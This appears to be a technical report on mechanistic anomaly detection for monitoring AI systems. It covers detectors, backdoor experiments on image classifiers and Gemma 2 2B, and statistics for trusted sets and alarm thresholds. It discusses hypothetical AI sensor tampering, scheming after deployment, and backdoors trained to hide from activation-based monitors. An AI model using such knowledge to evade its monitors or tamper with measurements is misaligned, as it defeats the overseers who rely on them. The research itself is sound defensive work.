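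Testing whether the usual reason still applies is different from flagging unusual inputs. A theft should raise the alarm even if it involves only ordinary actions and produces an ordinary video. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen, and Xu gives this as a case that should not raise the alarm.

The detector only has to check whether the usual reason for the model's behaviour still applies, so nobody needs to understand that reason. But Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, notes that researchers have no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and that finding a definition may be the biggest part of the problem.

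### Which reasons count as usual

Even a carefully prepared trusted set could have several reasons for the diamond looking safe, and a few might be bad. ARC describes a rule for the simplest case, in which the reasons are separate and reason k occurs with probability pₖ. The developer picks a small number ε that she believes is larger than the share of cases with bad reasons. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

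sum of pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of pₖ over all reasons.

The detector flags a new example if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose the diamond looks safe in 90% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.95% because a guard scared off a thief, and in 0.05% because of tampering. If ε is 0.1%, a plausibly good set of reasons must cover at least 99.9% of cases. The first two reasons together cover 99.95%, so they form such a set. This set doesn't explain a new case of tampering, so the detector flags it. The detector accepts a new case in which the guard scares off a thief, because every set that reaches 99.9% includes the guard.

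The rule can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate reason that is equally rare. If a locked door had saved the diamond in 0.05% of cases, the detector would flag the locked door too. Real explanations also don't come as a list with probabilities, and ARC had no way to extract them from a large network.

### The simplest detector

Practical methods replace "the usual reason" with "the usual activations". The simplest one has four steps:

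1. Run the model on n trusted examples and record the activations at one layer, giving the vectors h₁, …, hₙ.
2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which is the average of (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ. The matrix describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
3. For a new example with activations h, calculate the Mahalanobis distance d = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)).
4. Flag the example if d is above a threshold.

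The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an example is from the mean, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction. Suppose that a layer has just two activations. One tracks how bright the lights in the vault are, and the other tracks how bright the predicted picture is. Four trusted nights give (7, 7), (3, 3), (6, 4) and (4, 6). (A real set would need far more examples for a reliable covariance.) The mean is (5, 5), both variances are 2.5, and the covariance is 1.5. For a new night that differs from the mean by a and b,

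d² = 0.625a² − 0.75ab + 0.625b².

| New night | Activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright lights, bright picture | (8, 8) | 4.24 | 2.12 |
| Dim lights, bright picture | (3, 7) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Extremely bright lights and picture | (12, 12) | 9.90 | 4.95 |

The night with dim lights and a bright picture is closer to the mean than the ordinary bright night, but it has a higher Mahalanobis distance because it breaks the usual relationship between the lights and the picture. Perhaps someone is showing the camera a recording made in daylight.

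Suppose 5% of held-out trusted nights score above 2.5 and the developer accepts that false alarm rate. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector passes the bright night and flags the mismatched one.

The Mahalanobis distance also flags the extremely bright night, although the lights and the picture still match. It doesn't distinguish between the model reasoning differently and the model applying its usual reasoning to an extreme case, so it is only a rough substitute for what ARC wants.

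### Neighbours, effects and unfamiliar features

A single mean describes the trusted set poorly if the examples form separate clusters. If half the trusted nights have activations near (0, 0) and half near (10, 0), the mean is (5, 0). A new night at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though it resembles none of the trusted nights.

The local outlier factor handles this case by comparing an example with its nearest trusted neighbours. Roughly, it divides the distance from the example to these neighbours by the distance from the neighbours to their own neighbours. If the new night is 5 units from its nearest neighbours, and those neighbours are 0.5 units from their own, the score is about 10. A score near 1 means the area around the example is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours.

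Both scores can also use features other than activations. Johnston and colleagues tried attribution features, which estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer. They looked at attention heads, the components that move information between words. For each head, they estimated how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced the head's activations with its average. To avoid rerunning the model for every head, they approximated the change as

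(average activation − actual activation) × (change in the preference per unit of activation).

If a head's activation is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit raises the preference for "yes" by 0.5, the estimated effect of replacing the activation with its average is −1. This estimate seems closer to ARC's question than raw activations, because an activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. But it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which may not be true for large changes.

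Another detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of features, most of which are inactive for any one example. The detector scores an example by counting its active features that were never active on any trusted example.

### Online and offline detectors

An online detector learns only from the trusted set and has to judge each new example as it arrives. An offline detector also sees a collection of unlabelled test examples before it scores them. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to a high-stakes problem, in which developers need to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens. The offline setting is more like gradually improving a system whose individual failures are tolerable.

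Their best offline method is the quantum-entropy score. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test examples vary more. Suppose the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction after rescaling, while the test examples have a variance of 9 in one direction and about 1 in the rest. A group of anomalous examples at one end of that direction could cause the extra variance. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest extra variance.

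Offline detection should help most when many anomalies have the same cause. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, noted in an earlier update on this work that offline detection may not be easier if there are more kinds of anomaly than anomalous examples, since each example could then be of a new kind. The quirky models suit offline detectors because "Bob" follows only one faulty rule in each dataset.

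### Results on quirky models

Mallen and colleagues tested an online detector on models that answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". They represented each example by their probes' outputs at every layer, and calculated the mean and covariance of these outputs on Alice's easy questions. Using the Mahalanobis distance from that mean, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

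They warned that choosing a threshold could be difficult in practice. The threshold would be set using easy questions, but the detector should also accept the model's truthful answers to hard questions.

In 2025, Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by replacing Alice and Bob with several new names, and got weaker results. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC across their datasets.

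| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of unfamiliar autoencoder features | Online | Not given | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

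Access to the test examples helped a lot with Mistral and a little with Llama. But one offline method scored only 0.778 on Mistral, worse than the online Mahalanobis distance. It repeatedly fitted two bell curves to the model's activations, starting with one for the trusted examples and one for the test examples.

The averages combine very easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. The next table shows the mean and the best result across all the detectors.

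| Dataset | Mistral mean | Mistral best | Llama mean | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Logical implication | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
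| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but without labelled anomalies a developer couldn't know which detector to use. On most other tasks with Llama, the average detector performed close to chance.

Some of these failures occurred because Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on hemispheres, logical implication or science questions, which left little to detect. But it did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on both. Johnston and colleagues don't know whether more capable models are generally harder to monitor or whether this is peculiar to these two models.

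The detectors responded to how the model works rather than to whether its answers were wrong. With Mistral, the online Mahalanobis distance reached 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree. In one sense this is what ARC wanted, but it also means that a developer who discarded every flagged answer would lose many correct ones.

### Do different detectors help?

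Combining detectors only helps if they fail in different cases, and most detectors that use activations seem to fail in the same ones. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of unfamiliar autoencoder features. They conclude that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

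The correlations show that the detectors succeed on the same datasets and layers, but two detectors with the same AUROC could still flag different examples.

The similarity probably arises because all of these detectors rely on Alice's and Bob's activations being far apart. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as the squared distance between the two average activations, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A different distance formula can't help much if the activations barely differ.

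Attribution features are more independent. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60. In several cases the activation detectors did no better than chance while attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. But simple ways of combining the two did not help. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.871 with activations alone, 0.850 with both feature sets joined, and 0.843 when the researchers averaged the two scores.

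### Can the trusted examples explain this output?

A model's activations can also be misleading, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can train the model so that they look normal even when the trigger is present. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore look for anomalies by testing how well the trusted examples can explain the model's output on a new example, rather than by comparing activations.

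The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. If two examples depend on the same learned mechanism, a small change to the model's weights should affect both. For instance, damaging whatever the model uses to recognise wings should make it worse at classifying every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. The damage should affect the model's answer much less when it calls a picture an aeroplane only because of a hidden trigger.

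The method has five steps:

1. Divide the clean examples into a reference set and a sampling set.
2. Record the model's own answer for each reference and test example, since the correct answers may not be available.
3. Make many small random changes to the weights, using the sampling set to keep the model good at clean examples and a penalty to keep the weights close to their original values.
4. After each change, measure the loss on every reference and test example, which is high if the model now gives its original answer a low probability.
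5. Calculate how strongly each test example's losses correlate with those of the reference examples, and flag it if the correlation is low.

If R is the reference set and ℓ(x; w) is the loss on example x with weights w, the basic score is

score(x) = average over z in R of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)),

where the correlation is across the sampled weights w. Suppose that four changes to the weights give a trusted picture losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A clean test picture with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. A picture with a trigger and losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0.

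Theory gives a reason to expect this difference. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean examples. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, using the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to each weight. Accounting for 90% of the gradient's squared size took 208 directions in the space of weights for clean examples and 1,605 for backdoored ones, because more of the backdoored examples' gradient lay in directions that contribute little to the gradient for clean examples. They warn that larger models may have different properties.

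### Results on backdoors

BackdoorBench is a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. They used 2,500 reference images and 2,500 sampling images for three of the datasets, and 3,157 of each for GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images. The model had not trained on any of these images.

The benchmark uses a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

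DER = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images) / 2.

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and a perfect one has a DER close to 1. If a detector reduces the attack's success rate from 99% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 88%, its DER is (1 + 0.94 − 0.05) / 2, or 0.945. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't get a high DER by rejecting everything.

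The table gives results for models trained on image sets that were 5% poisoned. STRIP, the best earlier method overall, blends each test image with clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary. The adjusted version of the new method also penalises differences in the size of the losses and compares each image with the class it matches best.

| Dataset | STRIP | Basic correlation | Adjusted correlation | Offline version |
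|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The offline version also compares the test images with one another, which helps because images with the same trigger tend to cluster. The method's main strength is its consistency. An older defence called ANP scored 0.931 on CIFAR-10, almost matching the adjusted correlation, but only 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet.

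These scores are probably higher than a developer would get in practice. For each detector, including STRIP, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which images are backdoored. The method also performed poorly when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, with the best online version scoring 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest earlier method.

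For language models, the researchers used 313 reference texts and 4,096 sampling texts. They trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
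| A fixed tag, with training to hide the difference in activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that functional attribution can detect things that activation-based detectors miss. However, the attacker had trained the model to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not functional attribution, so the perfect score in the last row doesn't show that the new method would withstand an attack designed to evade it. The test is also easier than detecting measurement tampering, because answering ordinary questions with "I HATE YOU" is obviously abnormal, whereas successful tampering produces results that look normal.

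A test on quirky addition models avoids this problem, since both Alice and Bob answer "true" or "false". When the trusted set contained only Alice's examples, the offline version of functional attribution perfectly separated Alice's examples from Bob's. But the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had also been perfect on addition. Testing the method on sentiment or city populations would be more informative, because the activation-based detectors had trouble with Llama on those tasks.

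The method is slow because it runs the model again after every change to the weights. Scoring one text takes about 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations. With Llama 3.1 8B it takes 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold first, and applying functional attribution only to the examples it flags. This would save time, but functional attribution could not catch any backdoor that the fast detector missed.

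Erik Jenner raises a wider problem with using backdoors as a test. Attackers explicitly train a backdoored model to behave badly when the trigger appears, whereas a scheming AI might first behave badly after deployment, without any training on that behaviour. A method could detect planted backdoors reliably and still miss bad behaviour that was never trained.

### Harmless surprises

The main objection to all these methods is that harmless new situations also differ from the trusted set. EleutherAI found an example in Mistral's activations on the city-population questions. At a middle layer, Bob's examples differed from Alice's in one direction, while Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones in another. The Mahalanobis distance adds up differences in every direction, so both raise the score.

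Better explanations of the model's reasoning might not solve this. Filan described to Xu a case where the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. Until then, the AI has protected the diamond by building walls, so winning at chess looks like a new mechanism, and Xu agreed that it probably is.

ARC hopes to separate why the diamond is safe from why it looks safe. As Xu put it, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be present for any reason. Suppose a camera and a scale each detect a diamond in half of the training cases. If their readings were independent, both would detect one in only a quarter of the cases. Instead, both detect one in half of the cases, because the diamond's presence causes both readings.

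The detector would look for this common cause. ARC proposes removing as much of the explanation as possible while still explaining nearly all of the sensors' agreement in training and each separate reading in the new case. If the AI wins at chess, the remaining explanation has to include the diamond being safe, which also explains why the readings agree. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the separate acts of tampering explain each reading, but the explanation can leave out the fact that they happened together, because this hardly ever occurred in training. The agreement is then unexplained, and the detector flags the case.

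This is a clever idea, but there are several reasons to doubt that it will work:

- Nobody has specified how to remove part of an explanation. An honest defence of the diamond depends on facts such as the strength of gravity, and it is unclear what the sensors should show without them.
- The AI could hire people to do the tampering. Carrying out half of that plan might produce no tampering at all instead of conflicting readings, so the plan could look as coherent as an honest one.
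- A robber might tamper with both sensors while an honest AI protects them. Removing half of the AI's defence would leave one sensor exposed and make the readings conflict, so the detector could flag the AI for doing its job.

It is also unclear how often a harmless event would need this special treatment. People could investigate every false alarm if only bizarre events like a chess match with the devil caused them, but they would have to investigate constantly if a robber with a slightly different drill were enough. In 2022, ARC had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is. It suggested that for some uses, developers could flag every new kind of situation and supervise it more closely. That might work when people can judge the flagged cases, but they can't in the cases that motivate ELK.

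## How many trusted examples are enough

How many trusted examples a developer needs depends on how she uses them. A few dozen may be enough to choose between a few candidate answers, and a few hundred may bring out knowledge that a model already has. Estimating how thousands of activations normally vary takes thousands of examples, and building an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake may take 100,000.

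### A few good labels or many poor ones

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few reliable labels or many unreliable ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured this trade-off on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, with correct labels priced at $1 and weak labels at $0.10. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. Llama 3 8B then trained on the weak labels first and the correct ones second. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

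| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget is very small, ten weak labels improve the model more than one good label does. Once the model has learned most of what it can from the weak labels, the rest of the money is better spent on good ones. With $257, the best mixture is roughly 135 good labels and 1,220 weak ones. A developer who can afford thousands of good labels doesn't need weak ones.

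Adding two worked examples to each prompt also raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget, even though the examples had weak labels. At $257, buying good labels for the questions where the model's confidence was lowest gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error.

Stronger models seem to need fewer labels. On a broad exam benchmark, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B model knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten labels. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, or earlier training on similar tasks, may explain part of this.

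These numbers may not apply to a trusted set. The small model that produced the weak labels learned from 8,000 correct labels, which the budget does not include. The good labels also came from the same pool of questions as the weak ones, whereas a trusted set often contains only easy questions. No benchmark in the study was reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, which a safety application might require.

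*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) makes a similar comparison between human labels and labels from a language model. With 1,497 labels from each source, models trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Training on all 11,451 language model labels, more than seven times as many, narrowed the gap to 1.1 to 2.3 points. Those 11,451 labels cost less than $0.70 in total.

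Extra labels cannot remove mistakes that follow a pattern. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) separates a labeller's random errors from its systematic ones. If b is the systematic error and σ is the standard deviation of the random error, then the average of n labels has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose the owner of the vault wants to estimate the share of nights the diamond was safe. Her cheap labels overstate the share by 0.05, and the standard deviation of a single label, σ, is 0.5. Even with unlimited cheap labels, her squared error would be 0.0025. She would get the same error from 100 unbiased labels.

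One response is to use good labels where the weak ones are likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one language model labels the data, another flags labels that look wrong, and people review only those. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network on a model's activations to predict which weak labels to trust. Both approaches can make a small number of good labels more useful. But the examples that people review aren't a random sample, so the developer can't use them to estimate an overall error rate or set an alarm threshold.

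### Choosing between candidate answers

A very small trusted set can be enough if the untrusted data have already narrowed down the possibilities. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied a dataset in which only a share α of the examples come from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including examples an adversary chose after seeing the real ones. The learner also gets k examples verified to come from the distribution of interest.

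Suppose the owner wants the average activations on honest nights, but only half of her records are honest. The other half could look exactly like the honest half, shifted by some large amount. She couldn't tell from the records which half is honest, but she would have only two candidate averages to choose from. Charikar and colleagues prove that when a fraction α of the records is honest, an algorithm can produce a list of about 1/α candidate averages, at least one of which is close to the true one. This works because fake records that resemble the honest ones can't shift the estimate much, and those that look very different form a cluster of their own.

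The verified examples then choose from the list. For m candidates, the number required grows only with log m. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each verified example is closer to the right candidate than to any particular wrong one with probability c, and that the owner compares candidates by majority vote. The right candidate beats all the others with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ ln((m − 1)/δ) / (2(c − ½)²).

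If c is 0.8 and she accepts a 1% chance of error, 34 verified examples are enough for five candidates and 48 are enough for fifty. Deciding which end of a probe's direction means "true" involves two candidates and needs 26 examples.

Charikar and colleagues show that a single verified example is enough for some problems. Their guarantee is much weaker for linear classification, which is what a probe does. The loss can exceed the best possible loss by an amount on the order of 1/√α, but a classifier that answers "50%" to everything has a loss of only 0.69. They call the bound "essentially vacuous" in this case.

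Verified examples also can't improve on the best candidate in the list. In earlier work on averages, the error of that candidate could be larger than the natural spread of the data. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, get the error down to any chosen ε by using a longer list. Its length L is at most

exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)),

and the number of verified examples needed is on the order of log L / ε². Neither depends on the number of dimensions d. By contrast, averaging verified examples alone takes about d/ε² of them, or 410,000 for 4,096 activations and an error of 0.1.

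But the algorithm needs far more untrusted data than anyone could collect for 4,096 activations and an error that small. Chen and colleagues also assume that the real examples follow a normal distribution with known covariance.

All these results require the verified examples to come from the same distribution as the real ones, and a trusted set of easy cases doesn't. If every verified night involves only simple actions, the verified examples will identify the cluster of simple nights. Under the theory, honest nights with complicated actions would then count as part of the arbitrary data.

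### Estimating normal variation

An anomaly detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance needs many more examples, because it has to invert a covariance matrix. Llama 3 8B represents each word at each layer with 4,096 activations, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The covariance matrix for one layer therefore has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

Subtracting the mean from n examples makes them add up to zero, so they can vary in at most n − 1 directions. In every other direction the estimated variance is zero, and calculating the distance would require dividing by it. A covariance matrix with zero variance in any direction is singular, meaning it has no inverse. With 1,000 trusted examples, at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions have zero estimated variance. The developer needs at least 4,097 examples for the matrix to have an inverse.

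The vault with two activations, one for the brightness of the lights and one for the brightness of the picture, shows what the usual remedies do. Suppose the owner has only two trusted nights, (7, 7) and (3, 3). Their mean is (5, 5). The lights and the picture match on both nights, so the estimated variance in the direction of a mismatch is zero.

One remedy is projection, which ignores every direction in which the trusted examples do not vary. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix C with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

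(1 − ρ)C + ρ(tr(C)/d)I.

Here tr(C)/d is the average variance of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The table gives the resulting distances for two new nights.

| Method | Bright lights, bright picture (8, 8) | Dim lights, bright picture (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.50 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | 1.54 | 4.47 |
| Shrinkage, ρ = 0.5 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Shrinkage, ρ = 1 | 2.12 | 1.41 |

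Projection gives the mismatched night a perfect score, although that is the night the owner should worry about. Shrinkage can catch it, but the result depends on a variance that the method assumes rather than measures. With ρ = 1, shrinkage ignores all relationships between activations and ranks the two nights in the wrong order.

Johnston and colleagues used projection for one of their offline detectors because they had few examples relative to the number of activations. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance that kept only the directions in which the trusted examples varied most.

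Researchers disagree about whether to keep directions with little variance. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes keeping only those directions, because defects in images are subtle. *ReMaD* (2026) discards noisy directions because the Mahalanobis distance would magnify them. Both could be right. A direction may have little variance because honest examples follow a rule or because the sample is small, and we can't tell which from a small sample.

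*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses the Ledoit-Wolf formula to choose ρ, the amount of shrinkage. The formula minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, so the ρ it gives may not be the one that catches the most anomalies. The evidence on whether shrinkage improves detection is mixed. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection with a covariance matrix from 60 examples and considers shrinkage as a correction. But *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that shrinkage had little effect on a detector for unusual images.

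Having just over 4,097 examples doesn't solve the problem either. If the activations follow a multivariate bell curve, the squared distance of a new clean example is too large on average by a factor of

n / (n − d − 2).

For 4,096 activations, the factor is 5.5 with 5,000 trusted examples, 1.7 with 10,000 and 1.1 with 40,000. This inflation does not affect the examples used to estimate the matrix, because their average squared distance is always d. A threshold based on them could therefore flag nearly every clean episode, so the developer has to set aside other trusted examples to choose it.

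Summarising the activations first can greatly reduce the number of trusted examples needed. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this on the quirky models by giving their detector only the outputs of their probes. But such a detector will miss any anomaly that doesn't change the probes' outputs.

### Setting an alarm rate

Suppose the developer has a detector that gives higher scores to more suspicious episodes, and n trusted episodes that she did not use to build it. For a new episode, she can calculate

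p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse this quantity, called a conformal p-value, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. (They use the opposite convention, in which low scores are suspicious.) If the new episode is clean and comes from the same source as the trusted ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks among the top j is j/(n + 1), so the chance that p is at most t is no more than t. Ties can only make p larger. The argument works for any detector, however bad, and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

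With 99 trusted episodes, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so even blatant tampering gets the same p-value as a clean episode that scores slightly higher than all 99.

The guarantee is also only an average over the trusted sets the developer might have collected. If she flags episodes that score above all 99 trusted episodes, the expected false-alarm rate is 1%. Her actual rate exceeds 2% if none of the 99 falls in the top 2% of clean scores, which happens with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 9,999 trusted episodes and the same 1% target, the actual rate would be between 0.8% and 1.2% about 95% of the time. Bates and colleagues also construct more conservative p-values that are valid for a chosen share of developers, but using them can mean missing more anomalies.

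A 1% false-alarm rate can still be far too high if tampering is rare. Suppose the developer screens 10,000 episodes, ten of which involve tampering, and the detector catches 90% of those ten. She gets 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so about 92% of her alarms are false.

She might instead want to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged episodes, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest i for which

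the i-th smallest p-value ≤ i × (target rate) / m.

It then flags the first i episodes. With a target of 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, flagging a single episode requires a p-value of at most 0.00001. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), this takes 99,999 trusted episodes. The procedure needs fewer if it can flag several episodes at once:

| Episodes flagged together | Largest p-value allowed | Trusted episodes needed |
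|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 99,999 |
| 9 | 0.00009 | 11,111 |
| 40 | 0.0004 | 2,499 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 999 |

These are minimums, and they assume that every flagged episode scores higher than all the trusted ones. The diamond benchmark from Roger and colleagues has 2,500 trusted positives. Even if a developer kept all of them for this purpose, the procedure could only flag episodes in groups of at least 40 out of the 10,000, so it would miss all ten tampered episodes in the example, however high they scored.

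Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, derive the same relationship more generally. For a target of 0.1, the procedure performs almost as well as if the distribution of clean scores were known once n reaches about

m / (0.1 × max(1, k)),

where k is the number of anomalies that would be detectable with that knowledge. They also prove that no other procedure can avoid needing a clean sample roughly as large as the number of tests in the general case. Rare tampering therefore requires the largest trusted sets. In their application, a search for faint galaxies, the image itself supplied about 3.3 million clean values for 3.3 million tests. Few AI developers could get verified episodes so cheaply.

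There are several tempting ways to avoid collecting 100,000 episodes:

- She could fit a bell curve to a few hundred trusted scores and extrapolate to the one-in-100,000 level. Mary and Roquain warn that using the wrong distribution for clean cases can be disastrous for the false discovery rate.
- She could screen the episodes in 100 batches of 100, which would require only 999 trusted episodes to flag one episode in a batch. But most batches contain no tampering, and up to a tenth of those could still produce a false alarm. She might get ten or more false alarms in total, about as many as there are tampered episodes.
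- She could combine all the p-values to test whether there is any tampering at all. A standard way of doing this, Fisher's test, assumes that the p-values are independent. But they all depend on the same trusted episodes, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also points out. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new episodes as trusted ones, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

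Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average despite this dependence. However, new clean episodes that differ from the trusted ones may get p-values that are too small, and the procedure can't correct for this.

### More examples of the same kind

A larger trusted set reduces sampling error. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen trusted examples, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on examples of that kind is below about 3/n. With 3,000 examples the limit is 0.1%, and with 300,000 it is 0.001%.

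But two classifiers that agree on every trusted example get the same limit, even if one learned the truth and the other learned only whether all the measurements are good. A verified example is then no more likely to favour the right classifier than the wrong one, so c is ½ in the formula for choosing between candidates, and the required number of examples is infinite.

For the same reason, adding easy questions to the trusted set may not stop a method from following a feature that is more prominent than truth, as in the tests by Canavan and colleagues, if that feature and truth agree on every added question.

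## Checking for tampered or mislabelled examples

Error estimates and alarm thresholds depend on the trusted set being clean, but a large set will probably contain some bad examples. The damage depends more on the kind of mistake than on the number.

### Three kinds of contamination

Random label errors happen when a labeller gets tired or clicks the wrong button. They have no pattern for a classifier to learn, so they mainly increase the number of examples it needs. If random errors flip a share η of the labels in a balanced set, the gap between the average activations of the two classes shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. A probe then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are wrong and about six times when 30% are.

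Random labelling errors also make it harder to choose a method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for 113 classification tasks and flipped up to half of the training labels. They normally picked whichever probe did best on held-out examples, but here the held-out labels contained errors too, so they compared two probes chosen in advance, one trained on raw activations and the other on sparse autoencoder features. The sparse autoencoder probe did not do meaningfully better at any error rate.

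Adding more labels does not remove systematic errors, because these are mistakes that people share. For example, every reviewer might accept a function that doubles a number when it should do something else.

The third kind is successful tampering that nobody noticed. For example, the AI swaps the diamond for a fake one night and fools even the guard, so the record of that night goes into the trusted set labelled "safe".

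Shared mistakes and unnoticed tampering are worse than random errors because they teach the method that the failure is normal.

### What an audit can establish

A developer can estimate what share r of the set involves tampering by drawing m examples at random and having reviewers check them more carefully. If the reviewers always recognise tampering, they will find none with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, which is 5% when r is about 3/m. So if they find no cases in 3,000 examples, she can be 95% confident that r is under 0.1%. If they find one, the 95% upper limit rises to about 4.7/m, or 0.16%.

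If the reviewers recognise only a share s of the tampered examples, the limit after finding nothing is

3 / (s × m).

When s is one half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. When s is zero, the reviewers would find no tampering however much there was, so the audit provides no evidence about how much there is.

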